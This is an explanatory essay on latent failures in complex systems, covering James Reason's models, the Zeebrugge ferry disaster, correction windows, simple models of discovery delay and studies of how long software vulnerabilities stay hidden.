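# Latent failures and the delayed discovery of errors in complex systems

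## What is a latent failure?

A latent failure is a flaw, decision or action that sits in a system without visible effect until some event reveals it. A seized bearing in a standby pump, for example, can go unnoticed until the main pump stops. The term comes from the study of industrial accidents, where the British psychologist James Reason contrasted it with the active failure, an error that causes harm immediately. Safety specialists in aviation, nuclear power and health care now use the distinction too. It matters for any system whose builders rely on correcting mistakes later, because they cannot correct a mistake until someone notices it. Software developers rely on later correction, and so, increasingly, do people who use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to write code, give advice and make decisions.

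Reason came to the subject through errors that people notice within seconds. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, a history of his models, quote his account of an afternoon in the early 1970s when he spooned cat food into the teapot while making tea and feeding a noisy cat. The disasters of the 1980s were harder to explain as slips of this kind, because investigators of the Bhopal gas leak, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Chernobyl explosion and the fire at King's Cross underground station in London found causes that were much older than the accidents.

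### Active and latent failures

Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, defined latent failures as decisions or actions whose harmful results "may lie dormant for a long time". He distinguished them from active failures, which are "errors and violations having an immediate adverse effect", where a violation is a deliberate breach of a rule. Front-line staff, such as control room operators, ships' crews, train drivers, pilots and air traffic controllers, generally make active failures. Latent failures become evident only when they combine with a local trigger, such as an active failure, a technical fault or an unusual state of the system, and get past the system's defences. The people most likely to make them work far from the controls in both time and place, and include designers, senior decision makers, regulators, managers and maintenance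 staff.

Reason's account contains a definition and a generalisation about who tends to be responsible, and the two are easily confused. By definition, a latent failure was in the system well before anyone could have recognised that an accident had begun. Maintenance staff show the difference. A fitter works as close to the machinery as any operator, yet a bolt he leaves loose on Monday may not matter until the following winter. Some later writers distinguish active from latent failures by rank instead. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues describe active failures as the unsafe acts at the bottom of an organisation and latent failures as unsafe conditions higher up. Reason's test of timing is more useful for errors that no manager made.

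Health care adopted the same vocabulary. *Why Do Errors Happen?*, a National Academies chapter on patient safety, uses the example of a plane crash. The active error is the pilot crashing the plane, and the latent error is an undiscovered design fault that made the plane roll in a way the pilot could not control. The chapter also calls the operator's position the "sharp end" and the designer's or manager's position the "blunt end."

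Reason traced the difficulty of noticing latent failures to the way engineers make dangerous technology safe. They surround it with several independent protections, such as duplicate equipment, automatic shutdowns and physical barriers, an approach called defence in depth. As a result, most single failures, whether of a person or a part, no longer cause an accident. Reason considered this an enormous achievement, but one that also makes it harder for the people who run the system to see what is happening inside it. Cheap computers provided many of the defences, and operators moved further from the process they nominally controlled, until for much of the time their job was to check that the readings stayed within limits.

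When a plant has several safeguards, one can break without anyone noticing. If one of four breaks, the other three contain the next disturbance, and the operator sees the same thing as if all four were working. Nothing prompts anyone to repair the broken one. With only one safeguard, the next disturbance would expose the fault. People also grow used to a design defect and work around it, as the National Academies point out, and eventually stop recognising it as a defect.

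Managers also get little feedback about latent failures. Reason observed that they receive information about production quickly and in plain terms, while information about safety is intermittent, mostly negative and often deceptive, and may become compelling only after a serious accident. A cut in the maintenance budget shows up in the accounts the same quarter, but its effect on safety may not show up for years. In the meantime, the absence of accidents looks like evidence that the cut was harmless.

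### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left harbour with her bow doors open, flooded, and capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge. She was a roll-on/roll-off ferry, which vehicles board through large doors in the hull. According to the British government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), 193 people died. Mr Justice Sheen, who led the formal investigation, had confirmed 188 in his September 1987 report.

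The crew committed the active failures. Reason called the open doors an oversight that arose from a bizarre combination of such failures, which took effect on the same voyage. If the inquiry had stopped there, it would have identified only the sailors who had not done their jobs.

Local conditions made that day's oversight more dangerous. The tide was unusually high and the docking facilities did not suit the ship, so she was trimmed nose-down, which put her open bow lower in the water than usual.

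The latent failures had arisen earlier. The crew was overworked and too small, and management was pressing hard for the ship to meet a tight docking schedule at Dover. Sheen concluded that the people at the controls had inherited defects that others had created through poor design, conflicting goals, defective organisation and bad management decisions. Presumably much the same staffing and timetable had applied on earlier crossings that ended safely, and in that sense the failures were dormant. They had no visible effect by themselves, but they made it more likely that on some crossing somebody would forget to close the doors and nobody would have time to check.

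Reason holds that each cause in such an accident is necessary and none is sufficient. The nose-down trim would have been only a nuisance if the doors had been shut, and even with the doors open, the ship might have stayed afloat long enough for someone to see the problem if the bow had been riding high. Reason lists the trim among the local triggers, but only one of its two causes, the tide, was specific to that day. The other, the unsuitable berth, was a constant feature of the route and would be better classed as a latent failure.

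### Where the causes arise

Reason also offered figures from the nuclear industry, because a handful of famous disasters cannot show that latent failures are typical. Analysts at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) examined 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984, submitted by member utilities inside and outside the United States. They identified 387 root causes, a little over two per event. Human performance problems made up 52% of these, design deficiencies 33% and manufacturing deficiencies 7%, which together give the 92% that Reason described as man-made. External causes accounted for 3%, and other or unknown causes for 5%.

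INPO then attributed 43% of the human performance problems to deficient procedures or documentation, 18% to lack of knowledge or training, 16% to failure to follow procedures, 10% to deficient planning or scheduling, and 6% to miscommunication. The rest came from poor supervision, policy problems and other causes. Reason concluded from this that operators had initiated only about 8% of all the root causes.

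He does not show how he reached that figure, but it matches the breakdown's share for failure to follow procedures, which is 16% of 52%, or 8.3% of the total. If he used that line, the count is narrow, because an operator who turned the wrong valve for lack of training would be counted under training. Also attributing every cause in the training and miscommunication groups to operators raises their share to about 21%. Even on this reading, the least favourable to Reason, nearly four-fifths of the causes lie with someone or something else.

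The INPO figures support the claim that causes arise mostly in design, procedures, planning and manufacture rather than in operators' actions, but they do not show how long those causes had been hidden. The figures Reason reports group causes by type, not by date, so a deficient procedure written ten years before an event counts the same as one written the week before. The reports also cover only flaws that had already played a part in an event, so they omit defects that were still dormant in 1984.

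The early literature relied on individual cases for evidence of how long failures stay latent. Investigators traced events that contributed to the Challenger accident back nine years, according to the National Academies, and latent errors behind the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant back two years. Both intervals come from accidents serious enough to be investigated this way, so they provide little evidence about ordinary flaws.

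### Resident pathogens

Reason took his main comparison from medicine, which he had studied for two years before turning to psychology. He suggested that latent failures resemble "resident pathogens" in the human body, which cause disease only in combination with outside factors such as stress or toxic substances. On this view, accidents in well-defended systems, like cancers and heart disease, do not have single causes.

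Several assumptions follow from comparing latent failures to pathogens. The more pathogens a system holds, the more likely some combination of them will meet the triggers that complete an accident. Systems hold more pathogens when they are complex, opaque and tightly coupled, a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow meaning that one step follows another with no slack between. Simple systems hold fewer, but they also have fewer defences, so fewer pathogens are needed to cause an accident. People in higher positions in an organisation have more opportunity to introduce pathogens. Nobody can foresee every trigger, but someone with access to the system and knowledge of it can assess its pathogens in advance. Reason therefore thought that safety specialists would achieve more by finding latent failures than by trying to prevent active ones.

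The pathogen metaphor is loose as a theory and has some conflicting implications. A complex plant has more pathogens than a simple one, but it also takes more of them to make it fail, so the metaphor doesn't show which plant is safer. It is also unclear how to count pathogens. An undermanned ship might have one, or one for each missing sailor. Reason himself called the metaphor's terms "unacceptably vague" and said it was far from a workable theory. He also compared it with the idea of accident proneness, which collapsed once researchers found that the people who had the most accidents kept changing. He conceded that the pathogen idea would fare no better if investigators could identify latent failures only after the accident that exposed them.

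### Holes in the layers

The now familiar comparison to Swiss cheese came later. Larouzee and Le Coze record Reason's account that he and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched the first version in 1987. Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes, and Reason put holes in them. Rob Lee proposed the image of cheese in the early 1990s, and Reason (2000) gave it its familiar form in *Human error*, a short article for doctors. Each layer of defence, such as an alarm, an automatic shutdown, a surgeon, a pilot or a written procedure, is a slice of cheese with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through. Active failures open holes that usually close soon, while decisions by designers and managers can leave holes that last for years. Those decisions can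 also produce the understaffing, fatigue or time pressure under which people at the front line make mistakes.

The 2000 article also uses "latent conditions" where the 1990 paper used "latent failures". Larouzee and Le Coze, who interviewed Wreathall, report that he advised the change because a decision can create a weakness in a system without being an error. Reason accepted that the decisions behind latent conditions need not be mistaken. A manager who sets a sensible staffing level for one year's traffic has made no mistake, even if the traffic later doubles and that level becomes dangerous. The older term is still used, and in its broad sense it covers both mistaken decisions and reasonable ones that later prove dangerous.

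### A latent failure in generated code

To apply the distinction to an AI system, suppose a school authority uses one to write the part of its payroll program that calculates pension contributions. The code looks up each employee's contract by staff number and uses the first one it finds, which assumes that no employee holds two contracts at once. Nobody has stated this assumption, but it is true of every employee that year. The developer's tests pass, and a colleague reads the code, finds it clear and approves it. For three years every contribution is correct. Then a teacher takes a second, part-time post at the evening school, and the program calculates her contributions from only the first contract it finds. No error message appears, because the lookup has found a contract and the arithmetic is right.

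The assumption is the latent failure, and the second contract is the trigger, an ordinary event that is nobody's mistake. The tests and the review were layers of defence, but both missed the assumption because the developer and the colleague had only ever dealt with staff who held one post. If a payroll clerk sees that the teacher's contribution looks low and signs it off anyway, that is an active failure, but the harm would occur without it.

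If the same AI system had left out a closing bracket, the program would not have started, and the developer would have fixed the error within a minute. One system can make both kinds of error, so we cannot tell which kind an error is from what made it. Reason's test of timing therefore still applies to AI systems, but his generalisation about roles needs more care. An AI system acts as a designer when it writes code that others will run, and as an operator when it controls equipment or deletes files directly.

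The later term, "latent condition", also avoids a dispute about intention. Reason's concept of error, as the National Academies explain it, makes sense only in relation to an intention, and people disagree about whether a code generator has any. The assumption was a latent condition in the payroll program from the first day, whether or not the code generator that put it there intended anything.

The payroll case differs from Zeebrugge in that the failure can go unnoticed after it is triggered. At Zeebrugge, no one could overlook the capsized ferry, so the trigger and the discovery came together. The teacher's shortfall appears on her pension statement from the month she takes the second post, but she may not study the statement until she is about to retire.

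## When does a discovery come too late?

The teacher in the payroll example can still recover her missing contributions if she reads her pension statement early enough. On the Herald of Free Enterprise, anyone who noticed the open bow doors after the ship had flooded noticed too late. Three quantities separate the two cases. The discovery delay is the time from the making of an error to the moment someone recognises it. The repair delay is the time from then until someone has corrected the error wherever it has effect. The correction window is the time after the error during which a correction can still prevent or undo the harm in question. A correction comes in time if

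discovery delay + repair delay < correction window.

Even an immediate discovery can come too late if the response is slow. On 17 February 2014 the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome told ground control that he had hijacked the plane and was heading for Geneva. The authorities knew at once, but the Swiss air force sent no escort, because it did not fly before 8 a.m. on weekdays, and the plane landed at 6:02. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) uses the case to introduce time-based security, which the security writer Winn Schwartau proposed in 1999. Schwartau writes it as P > D + R, where P is how long a protection holds, D the time to detect an attack and R the time to respond. In his example, robbers smash the window of a jewellery shop. Ordinary glass gives no protection, so P is zero, and the robbers have the 121 seconds he allows for the alarm and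 the police response. The owner could pay for a faster alarm, but glass that holds for three minutes would also work.

### The same inequality in safety engineering

Car makers apply this test to faults in steering, brakes and other electronic systems. Their standard, ISO 26262, calls the correction window the fault-tolerant time interval. According to Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, the 2018 edition defines it as "the minimum time span from the occurrence of a fault" in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that the time to detect the fault plus the time to react by entering a safe state is the fault handling time interval, which must be shorter than the fault-tolerant one. Suppose a car's electric steering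 starts to pull left, and the car could leave its lane 200 milliseconds later. If the electronics take 80 milliseconds to confirm the fault and 70 to switch off the motor, they finish with 50 milliseconds to spare.

The word "minimum" in the definition matters because a designer has to allow for the steering failing at the worst moment, such as on a bend with a lorry alongside, when the typical window would be too long.

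In refineries and chemical plants, process safety time is the time between a failure in the process or its basic control system that could lead to a hazardous event and the event itself. It assumes that the safety function, which might be a valve that cuts off the heat when the pressure in a vessel rises too far, does nothing. The second edition of the plants' standard, IEC 61511, added this definition, which Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) reproduces. Under the standard, process safety time depends only on the process, so a better sensor can speed up detection but can't lengthen the time available. The safety function must also finish acting early enough to allow for lags such as the cooling of a vessel. Clause 10.3.2, as read out on Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), requires designers to specify, for each safety function, a response time that brings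 the process to a safe state within the process safety time.

Not all of that time is available for responding. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a refining trade magazine, divides it at the trip point, the reading at which the safety function starts to act. If a vessel would burst ten minutes after a valve sticks, and the pressure takes seven minutes to reach the trip point, the safety function has three minutes to work. Latent failures can leave no time at all. The first sign of the payroll program's false assumption was a low contribution, which was itself the harm. An alarm on the program's output would have come too late, and only someone who went looking in the code could have caught the error in time.

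Engineers also find it hard to say when the window closes. Jones and colleagues note that car makers can record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement for when the hazardous event begins. They propose scoring the danger of a collision from 0 to 100, using factors such as speed, distance, traffic and visibility. Testers would introduce a fault, time how long the score takes to cross a threshold, and use the shortest time as the interval between the fault and the hazardous event. Car makers can repeat this test as often as they like, but nobody can do the same with a pension, so any figure for the correction window of a payroll error will be much rougher.

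### Three windows

One error can have several correction windows, depending on which harm we want to avoid. The window for preventing any harm closes when harm begins, which in the payroll case is the month the teacher takes her second post. Until then, a correction takes only some of a programmer's time.

The harm can still be undone for a time after it is too late to prevent it. The school authority can pay the missing contributions with interest for as long as she is still working, and perhaps afterwards. But if she has already sold her house because her pension looked too small, the back payment doesn't restore what she lost. At Zeebrugge, the chance to prevent the harm and the chance to undo it ended almost together.

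Economists have explained why information loses its value once a decision is irreversible. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, is named after a concept that Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, introduced in 1974: the value of what a decision maker learns by delaying an irreversible step. In the chapter's example, an owner can clear a forest for farming now or wait until she knows whether it has some special value, such as useful genetic material. If it does, keeping the forest brings in 320 over the whole period, while waiting and then clearing it brings in 140. If it doesn't, keeping it brings in only 60, and waiting and then clearing it still brings in 140. An owner who waits can choose the better option in either case, but one who has already cleared the land can't act on what she learns. The OECD adds that irreversibility comes in degrees, since a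 second forest may grow that looks like the first but has a different ecology. Similarly, a late discovery may still leave time to undo part of a harm.

A discovery can also come too late to fix an error in one place, because other people have already copied it or built on it. Suppose the authority shares its payroll program with forty other authorities. The teacher's contributions are no harder to correct, but someone now has to find and fix forty-one programs, along with any reports and budgets that rely on them.

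In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the "dilemma of control". While a technology is young enough to change easily, people know too little about its harms to justify changing it, and by the time they know, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car, which designers could have altered easily in 1908, when nobody could foresee its effect on the air. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that change becomes harder as technologies grow more interdependent, because changing one means changing many others. Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, or "corrigible", whose mistakes people can discover quickly and cheaply, and whose costs are small and quick to remove.

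Croy objects that corrigibility is expensive and that nobody can say how much of it is worth having without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. The objection is strongest for something wholly new, since nobody in 1908 could have priced a system for monitoring exhaust fumes. It is weaker for payroll errors, which people have made often enough to estimate how common they are, and Croy himself expects predictions to improve with experience. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge had other remedies, among them making a technology's performance less sensitive to error and keeping several options open. Like the jeweller's stronger glass, these lengthen the window but don't change the delays.

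### Harm that accumulates

A late discovery can still be very valuable if the harm builds up over time. Suppose the teacher loses £600 in contributions every year for twenty years and, for simplicity, that past losses can't be recovered. A correction after fifteen years saves £3,000 of the £12,000. If harm accrues at a constant rate a over a period T, a correction at time t prevents a(T − t) of it, so each month of delay adds the same amount of harm and there is no single deadline. If the harm is a single irreversible event of size H at time w, a correction prevents all of it before w and none of it afterwards. A discovery after w may still help other people, as the Zeebrugge inquiry could help passengers on other ferries.

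The harm from asbestos accumulates on a national scale. In *Asbestos*, a history of missed warnings, Gee and Greenberg trace the earliest account of the danger to 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported injuries to workers' lungs. In a passage quoted in *The Precautionary Principle*, by the anti-asbestos campaign group IBAS, they cite a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have saved the Netherlands some 34,000 victims and 41 billion guilders. That is about 1,200 people for each year of delay, and 1965 was already 67 years after Deane's report.

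Most of that delay came after the discovery. Officials ignored Deane. Britain's first dust regulations followed in 1931, and the authorities had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. The cancers were also slow to appear. Lung cancer took 20 to 25 years from first exposure, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, took about 40 years on average. It could be too late to protect a worker decades before any symptom, but a correction could still protect every new recruit. Gee and Greenberg describe a further problem, the "latency lacuna". In 1955 few employees had worked under improved dust controls for the 20 to 25 years that lung cancer takes to appear, so nobody could tell whether the improvement was enough. By the time anyone could tell, conditions had changed again.

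### Discovery at a constant rate

To estimate how many errors people will correct in time, we need an assumption about how discoveries arrive. The simplest is that people find each hidden error at a constant rate d, whatever the error's age. The share still hidden after a time w is then e^(−dw), and the mean discovery delay is 1/d. If the mean delay is two years, d is 0.5 a year, and e^(−0.5), or 61%, of errors remain hidden after one year. Finding 90% of errors within a year would require a mean delay of about five months.

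A repair delay r uses up part of the window, so the share of errors that miss the deadline becomes e^(−d(w − r)). If each repair takes three months, 69% of the errors miss a one-year window. If each repair takes longer than a year, all of them miss it.

Harm seldom occurs at a fixed time. Suppose that it, like discovery, occurs at a constant rate. If h is the rate of harm and d the rate of discovery, the share of errors that cause harm before anyone finds them is h/(h + d). If harm occurs on average once in ten years and discovery once in two, h is 0.1 per year and d is 0.5. Discovery is then five times as likely as harm in any given month, and harm comes first for one error in six. The share depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so it would still be one in six if both were a tenth as high.

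The one-in-six figure assumes that people repair errors as soon as they discover them. If repairs take time r, people prevent the harm in only e^(−hr) × d/(h + d) of cases. With a repair delay of two years, harm occurs before the repair for 32% of errors instead of 17%, even though people discover them just as fast.

### Easy and hard errors

An average delay misleads when some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all errors cause crashes or obvious nonsense, and people find each of these at a rate of 4 a year, or after three months on average. They find each of the other errors at a rate of 0.1 a year, or after ten years on average. The mean delay for all errors is then a little over five years. The table compares this mixture with a single constant rate that has the same mean.

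| Time since the error | Still hidden, mixture | Still hidden, single rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% | 95% |
| 1 year | 46% | 82% |
| 5 years | 30% | 38% |
| 10 years | 18% | 14% |
| 20 years | 7% | 2% |

A single rate based on the average delay overstates the share of errors remaining for the first seven years and understates it after that. Averaging the rates instead gives 2.05 discoveries a year, which would leave only 13% of errors after one year, when the true figure is 46%. Almost all the errors that remain after a year are hard ones, so the overall pace of discovery has dropped from about 2 a year to under 0.2, even though nobody has stopped looking.

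Records of real discoveries fit a mixture of rates better than a single rate. Farhang and Grossklags examined the VERIS Community Database, a collection of publicly disclosed security breaches, and found 150 malware and hacking incidents with an exact discovery time. The mean time to discovery was 198 days. At a constant rate with that mean, 10% of the intrusions would be discovered within 20 days and 26% within 60, but the actual figures were 23% and 33%. About 72% were discovered before the mean, compared with the 63% expected at a constant rate, and the slowest took six years. The data are thin, since the 150 come from 1,795 incidents and many organisations reported delays in round weeks or months.

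Four of the incidents also have exact figures for how long the intruders took to remove data, and in all four they had it before anyone noticed. In one case the intruders took two days to remove the data, and the victim took fifteen to notice. We can infer little from these four cases about how often defenders are in time, however, because when defenders catch an intruder before any data is stolen, the database has no theft time to record.

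The database also leaves out every intrusion that nobody has yet discovered. Data on discovery delays generally have this gap, which we can call unfound-error bias. Suppose a manager checks the records one year after a batch of errors drawn from the mixture above. Her staff have found 54% of them, with an average delay of about three months, so she may reasonably conclude that they find errors fast, but the true average delay for the whole batch is over five years.

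### Where the model breaks down

A constant rate of discovery is a poor model of scheduled checks. Auditors come once a year, and maintenance staff test a standby pump at set intervals, so discoveries come in bunches. Some errors are also never found, contrary to what a constant rate implies, because they outlast all the records that could expose them or because an organisation replaces the system first.

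The formula h/(h + d) treats harm and discovery as independent, but Reason's triggers can cause both. The odd case that makes a program fail for a customer may be one that a tester would have tried. Attackers also violate the assumption, because they search for flaws in order to exploit them. And harm does not always reveal its cause, as the teacher's shortfall shows. If it doesn't, and discovery continues at a rate of 0.5 a year, the harm goes on for another two years on average.

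The errors may not be independent. Forty-one copies of one payroll program contain the same mistake, and whoever finds it could tell all forty-one authorities. The model's 61% may be right as an average over many such mistakes, but for this one, either all the authorities will have been warned or none will. An AI system that writes the same assumption into many programs produces the same kind of cluster, except that there may be no list of the programs.

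Finally, the model holds the repair delay fixed, but the delay grows as people copy the error. Suppose programmers copy each version of the payroll routine, including the copies, at a rate g of 0.25 a year. If the discovery rate d is 0.5 a year, the mean number of versions when someone discovers the error is d/(d − g), which is two. If g is 0.5 a year or more, the mean is infinite, because the few errors that stay hidden longest are copied so many times. In practice, copying stops when everyone who wants the routine has it. More copies also give more people a chance to notice the mistake, which raises d. So people may find an error in a popular routine sooner than one in an obscure routine and still take longer to correct it, because they have to track down every copy.

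## How long do software vulnerabilities stay hidden?

Software is a good place to look for a realistic discovery rate for the constant-rate model because programmers keep dated records of their changes. A version control system such as Git stores a project's history as a series of commits, which are saved changes with a date, an author and a message. Once developers fix a security flaw, or vulnerability, researchers can search backwards from the commit that fixed it to find the one that introduced it. The time between the two commits is the vulnerability lifetime. It includes the discovery delay and the part of the repair delay before the project's own code is correct, but not the time users then take to install the new version.

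Most studies use vulnerabilities listed in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of publicly known software flaws. Each entry has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number.

### Dating the start

The commit that fixed a vulnerability is fairly easy to find, because developers often quote the CVE number in the commit message, but the one that introduced it is harder to find. Researchers can run Git's "blame" command, which shows which commit last changed each line of a file, on the lines that the fix altered. However, those lines may have several different dates, and the last person to touch a line may only have renamed a variable in it.

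In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), Li and Paxson dated each flaw using the most recent date among the lines that its fix changed or deleted. This usually gives a lower bound on the flaw's age. For 6.5% of the flaws, the bound was less than ten days because someone had edited the same code shortly before the fix.

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, averaged the dates instead. They also ran the command on the lines around any code that the fix added, since many flaws consist of a missing check and leave no faulty line to delete. Each commit then counts in proportion to the number of lines that point to it:

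estimated start = (b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + bₙdₙ) / (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ),

where dᵢ is the date of commit i and bᵢ is the number of lines pointing to it. Suppose a fix changes eight lines, six from the start of 2012 and two from the start of 2018. The average dates the flaw to the middle of 2013, while Li and Paxson's rule dates it to 2018.

To test both rules, Alexopoulos and colleagues used 1,171 flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), the Chromium browser and the Apache web server. Developers and other researchers had already traced the origins of these flaws, whose mean lifetime was 1,248 days. Li and Paxson's rule underestimated lifetimes by 347 days on average, while the weighted average overestimated them by 117. The errors of the weighted average had a standard deviation of 933 days, so an estimate for a single flaw is nearly useless, but most of the errors cancel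 in a large group. The researchers gave a margin of about 176 days either way for the mean of 100 flaws, and they reported no mean for fewer than 20.

Some flaws are removed by accident and later reintroduced. A programmer introduced one kernel flaw in 2015, and about a year later a code cleanup removed it without anyone recognising it as a security problem. Another change brought it back six months after that, and developers fixed it permanently within a month. Alexopoulos and colleagues count the whole period as one lifetime. Many users install only critical patches, so they would never have received the accidental repair.

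### Four years on average

The researchers used this method to study 5,914 recorded vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, all written mainly in C and C++, and obtained lifetimes for 5,436 of them. The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, or about four years, and the median was 1,078 days. Lifetimes differed widely between projects, as these five show.

| Project | What it is | Mean lifetime (days) | Median (days) |
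|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | Browser code underlying Google Chrome | 758 | 585 |
| Firefox | Browser | 1,339 | 1,082 |
| Linux kernel | Core of an operating system | 1,733 | 1,364 |
| OpenSSL | Encryption library | 2,602 | 2,509 |
| Tcpdump | Tool for inspecting network traffic | 3,169 | 3,236 |

If the 117-day overshoot applies to all the flaws with untraced origins, the true overall mean is closer to 1,400 days. That correction is small compared with the difference between Chromium's two years and OpenSSL's seven.

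The lifetimes closely follow an exponential distribution, as the constant-rate model predicts. A mean of 1,501 days corresponds to a discovery rate of about 0.24 a year, and the share of flaws still present after t days is e^(−t/1501). The model predicts that 78% remain after one year, close to the 80% observed on day 376. It also predicts that 30% remain after five years and that removing 90% takes about nine and a half years. The fit holds for lifetimes up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of the data. Beyond that, the model predicts too many very old flaws, because no flaw can be older than the code it is in. If every flaw caused harm exactly one year after it was introduced, defenders working at this pace would prevent the harm from about one in five.

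It is odd that a single rate fits so well, because combining projects with mean lifetimes of two to nine years should produce more very short and very long lifetimes than one rate allows. The data may undercount the short lifetimes for two reasons. Developers seldom request CVE numbers for bugs that they fix before the next release, so many quickly discovered bugs never enter the sample. The weighted average can also date a new flaw in an old file too early. The fit is poorer for some of the smaller projects. Under a constant rate, the median should be 69% of the mean, but for OpenSSL it is 96%, and for Tcpdump the median is higher than the mean.

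Li and Paxson thought some types of flaw were harder to find than others. In their data, the median lifetime was 230 days for SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, and 781 days for buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found differences between types when they combined all the projects, but the differences were not statistically significant within Linux, Chromium or Firefox alone. They appeared in the combined data because projects with long lifetimes had more flaws of certain types. Errors such as infinite loops had the longest mean lifetime of any type across all projects, 1,761 days, but the shortest within Firefox, 715 days.

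Severity makes almost no difference to how long a flaw stays hidden either. Li and Paxson found a correlation of −0.06 between a flaw's severity score and its lifetime. We would expect this if a flaw's danger has no visible effect until somebody exploits it.

### Why fixed flaws are getting older

Alexopoulos and colleagues grouped the flaws by the year they were fixed and found that the mean lifetime rose by about 43 days a year. The rise was clear in Chromium, Linux and the Apache web server and less certain in four other projects. The remaining four, including Firefox, had no particular trend.

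The researchers considered two explanations for the rising average age of the flaws being fixed. The optimistic one, which a prominent kernel developer had offered in 2010, is that programmers fix flaws faster than they create them, so most of the remaining flaws are old. The pessimistic one is that programmers introduce flaws at least as fast as before, and the flaws they fix are getting older because the code is getting older. Under the optimistic explanation, young flaws should have become rarer and the distribution of ages should have lost its exponential shape. It kept that shape while its mean grew, so the researchers thought the pessimistic explanation more likely.

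The mean lifetime of software flaws can rise even if no one has become worse at finding them. Suppose programmers introduce flaws at a steady pace from the start of a project, and people find each flaw at a constant rate d. Because no flaw can be older than the project, the flaws fixed at time T have a mean lifetime of 1/d − T/(e^(dT) − 1). At the measured rate of 0.24 a year, the mean is two years for flaws fixed five years after the start, a little over three years at ten, and 3.7 years at fifteen, which is a rise of about 60 days a year over the decade. A rise of 43 days a year could therefore come entirely from projects getting older.

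Encouragingly, the researchers found that flawed code is on average younger than the rest of the code in the same project, which means people do remove flaws as code ages. In Chromium the gap is widening, and the researchers suggest that the oldest parts of some projects may be running out of flaws. They acknowledge that the gap would also widen if nobody were searching those parts, but they doubt that people search the oldest code much differently from other old code.

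### Why the studies disagree

Other studies give typical lifetimes from just over a month to more than five years. Much of the difference comes from what each one measures.

| Study | Flaws | Interval measured | Median (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Paxson | 3,094 in 682 projects | Latest change to the affected lines, to the fix | 438 (median of project medians) |
| Iannone and colleagues | 3,663 in 1,096 projects | Commits that contributed to the flaw, to the fix | At least 511 |
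| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 5,914 in 11 projects | Weighted average date of suspect lines, to the last fix | 1,078 |
| Przymus and colleagues | 6,464 in the Linux kernel | Introducing commit, to the fix in each long-term version | 1,976 |
| Sridharkumar and colleagues | 20,951 in GitHub projects | First public trace, to the database entry | 35 |

The medians in the table differ by a factor of about two and a half, although Alexopoulos and colleagues describe their results as differing from Li and Paxson's by an order of magnitude. Li and Paxson's rule for dating the start of a flaw accounts for part of the difference, and their choice of projects probably accounts for more. Most of their 682 projects contributed a single flaw, and they gave each project equal weight in the median, so a small web application counted as much as the Linux kernel. Without that weighting, a third of their flaws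 had lasted more than three years. Earlier researchers who dated flaws by hand found lifetimes nearer to those of Alexopoulos and colleagues. According to Li and Paxson, one such study put the median for the OpenBSD operating system above 2.6 years, and others put the mean for Ubuntu's version of the Linux kernel at about five.

Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues (2023), in *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, also studied a broad range of projects, hosted on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found that on average at least four commits contributed to each flaw, so a flaw's measured lifetime depends heavily on which commit is counted as its start. Alexopoulos and colleagues use the earliest when they know the true origins. Iannone and colleagues also checked a sample of 376 matches between flaws and commits by hand and found that their tracing method was right in 68% of them.

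The longest median comes from *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026), which studied flaws that the Linux kernel project has recorded since it began issuing its own CVE numbers in February 2024. The project maintains several long-term versions, which receive fixes for years but few other changes. The researchers counted a flaw once for each long-term version that contained it, which turned 6,464 flaws into 32,857 observations. A flaw that has been in the kernel for years is likely to be in more versions than a recent one, and so to be counted more often. The median also includes the time developers needed to adapt each fix to each version.

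The median rose steadily from 1,112 days in the newest of the six versions to 2,677 in the oldest. Przymus and colleagues conclude that newer versions receive fixes sooner and advise users to upgrade. That may well be good advice, but the pattern has another likely cause. Most flaws in an old version were there when developers stopped adding features to it, so a flaw they fix in it today is usually several years old. The newest version can also contain young flaws, which lowers its median even if developers repair every version equally fast.

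*Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured a different delay, from the earliest trace of a flaw on GitHub, such as a bug report or a fix, to its publication in the National Vulnerability Database. The median was only 35 days, but 15.4% of the flaws took a year or more. These are delays in repairing and announcing flaws, and most come after somebody has recognised the problem. The researchers examined 94 of the slow cases by hand. In 65, developers had fixed the flaw long before the database listed it, and in 27, the maintainers had misjudged the flaw's importance or put other work first. One user reported a flaw in the open-source program Glances in February 2017, and its maintainers postponed the repair from one release to the next until July 2021.

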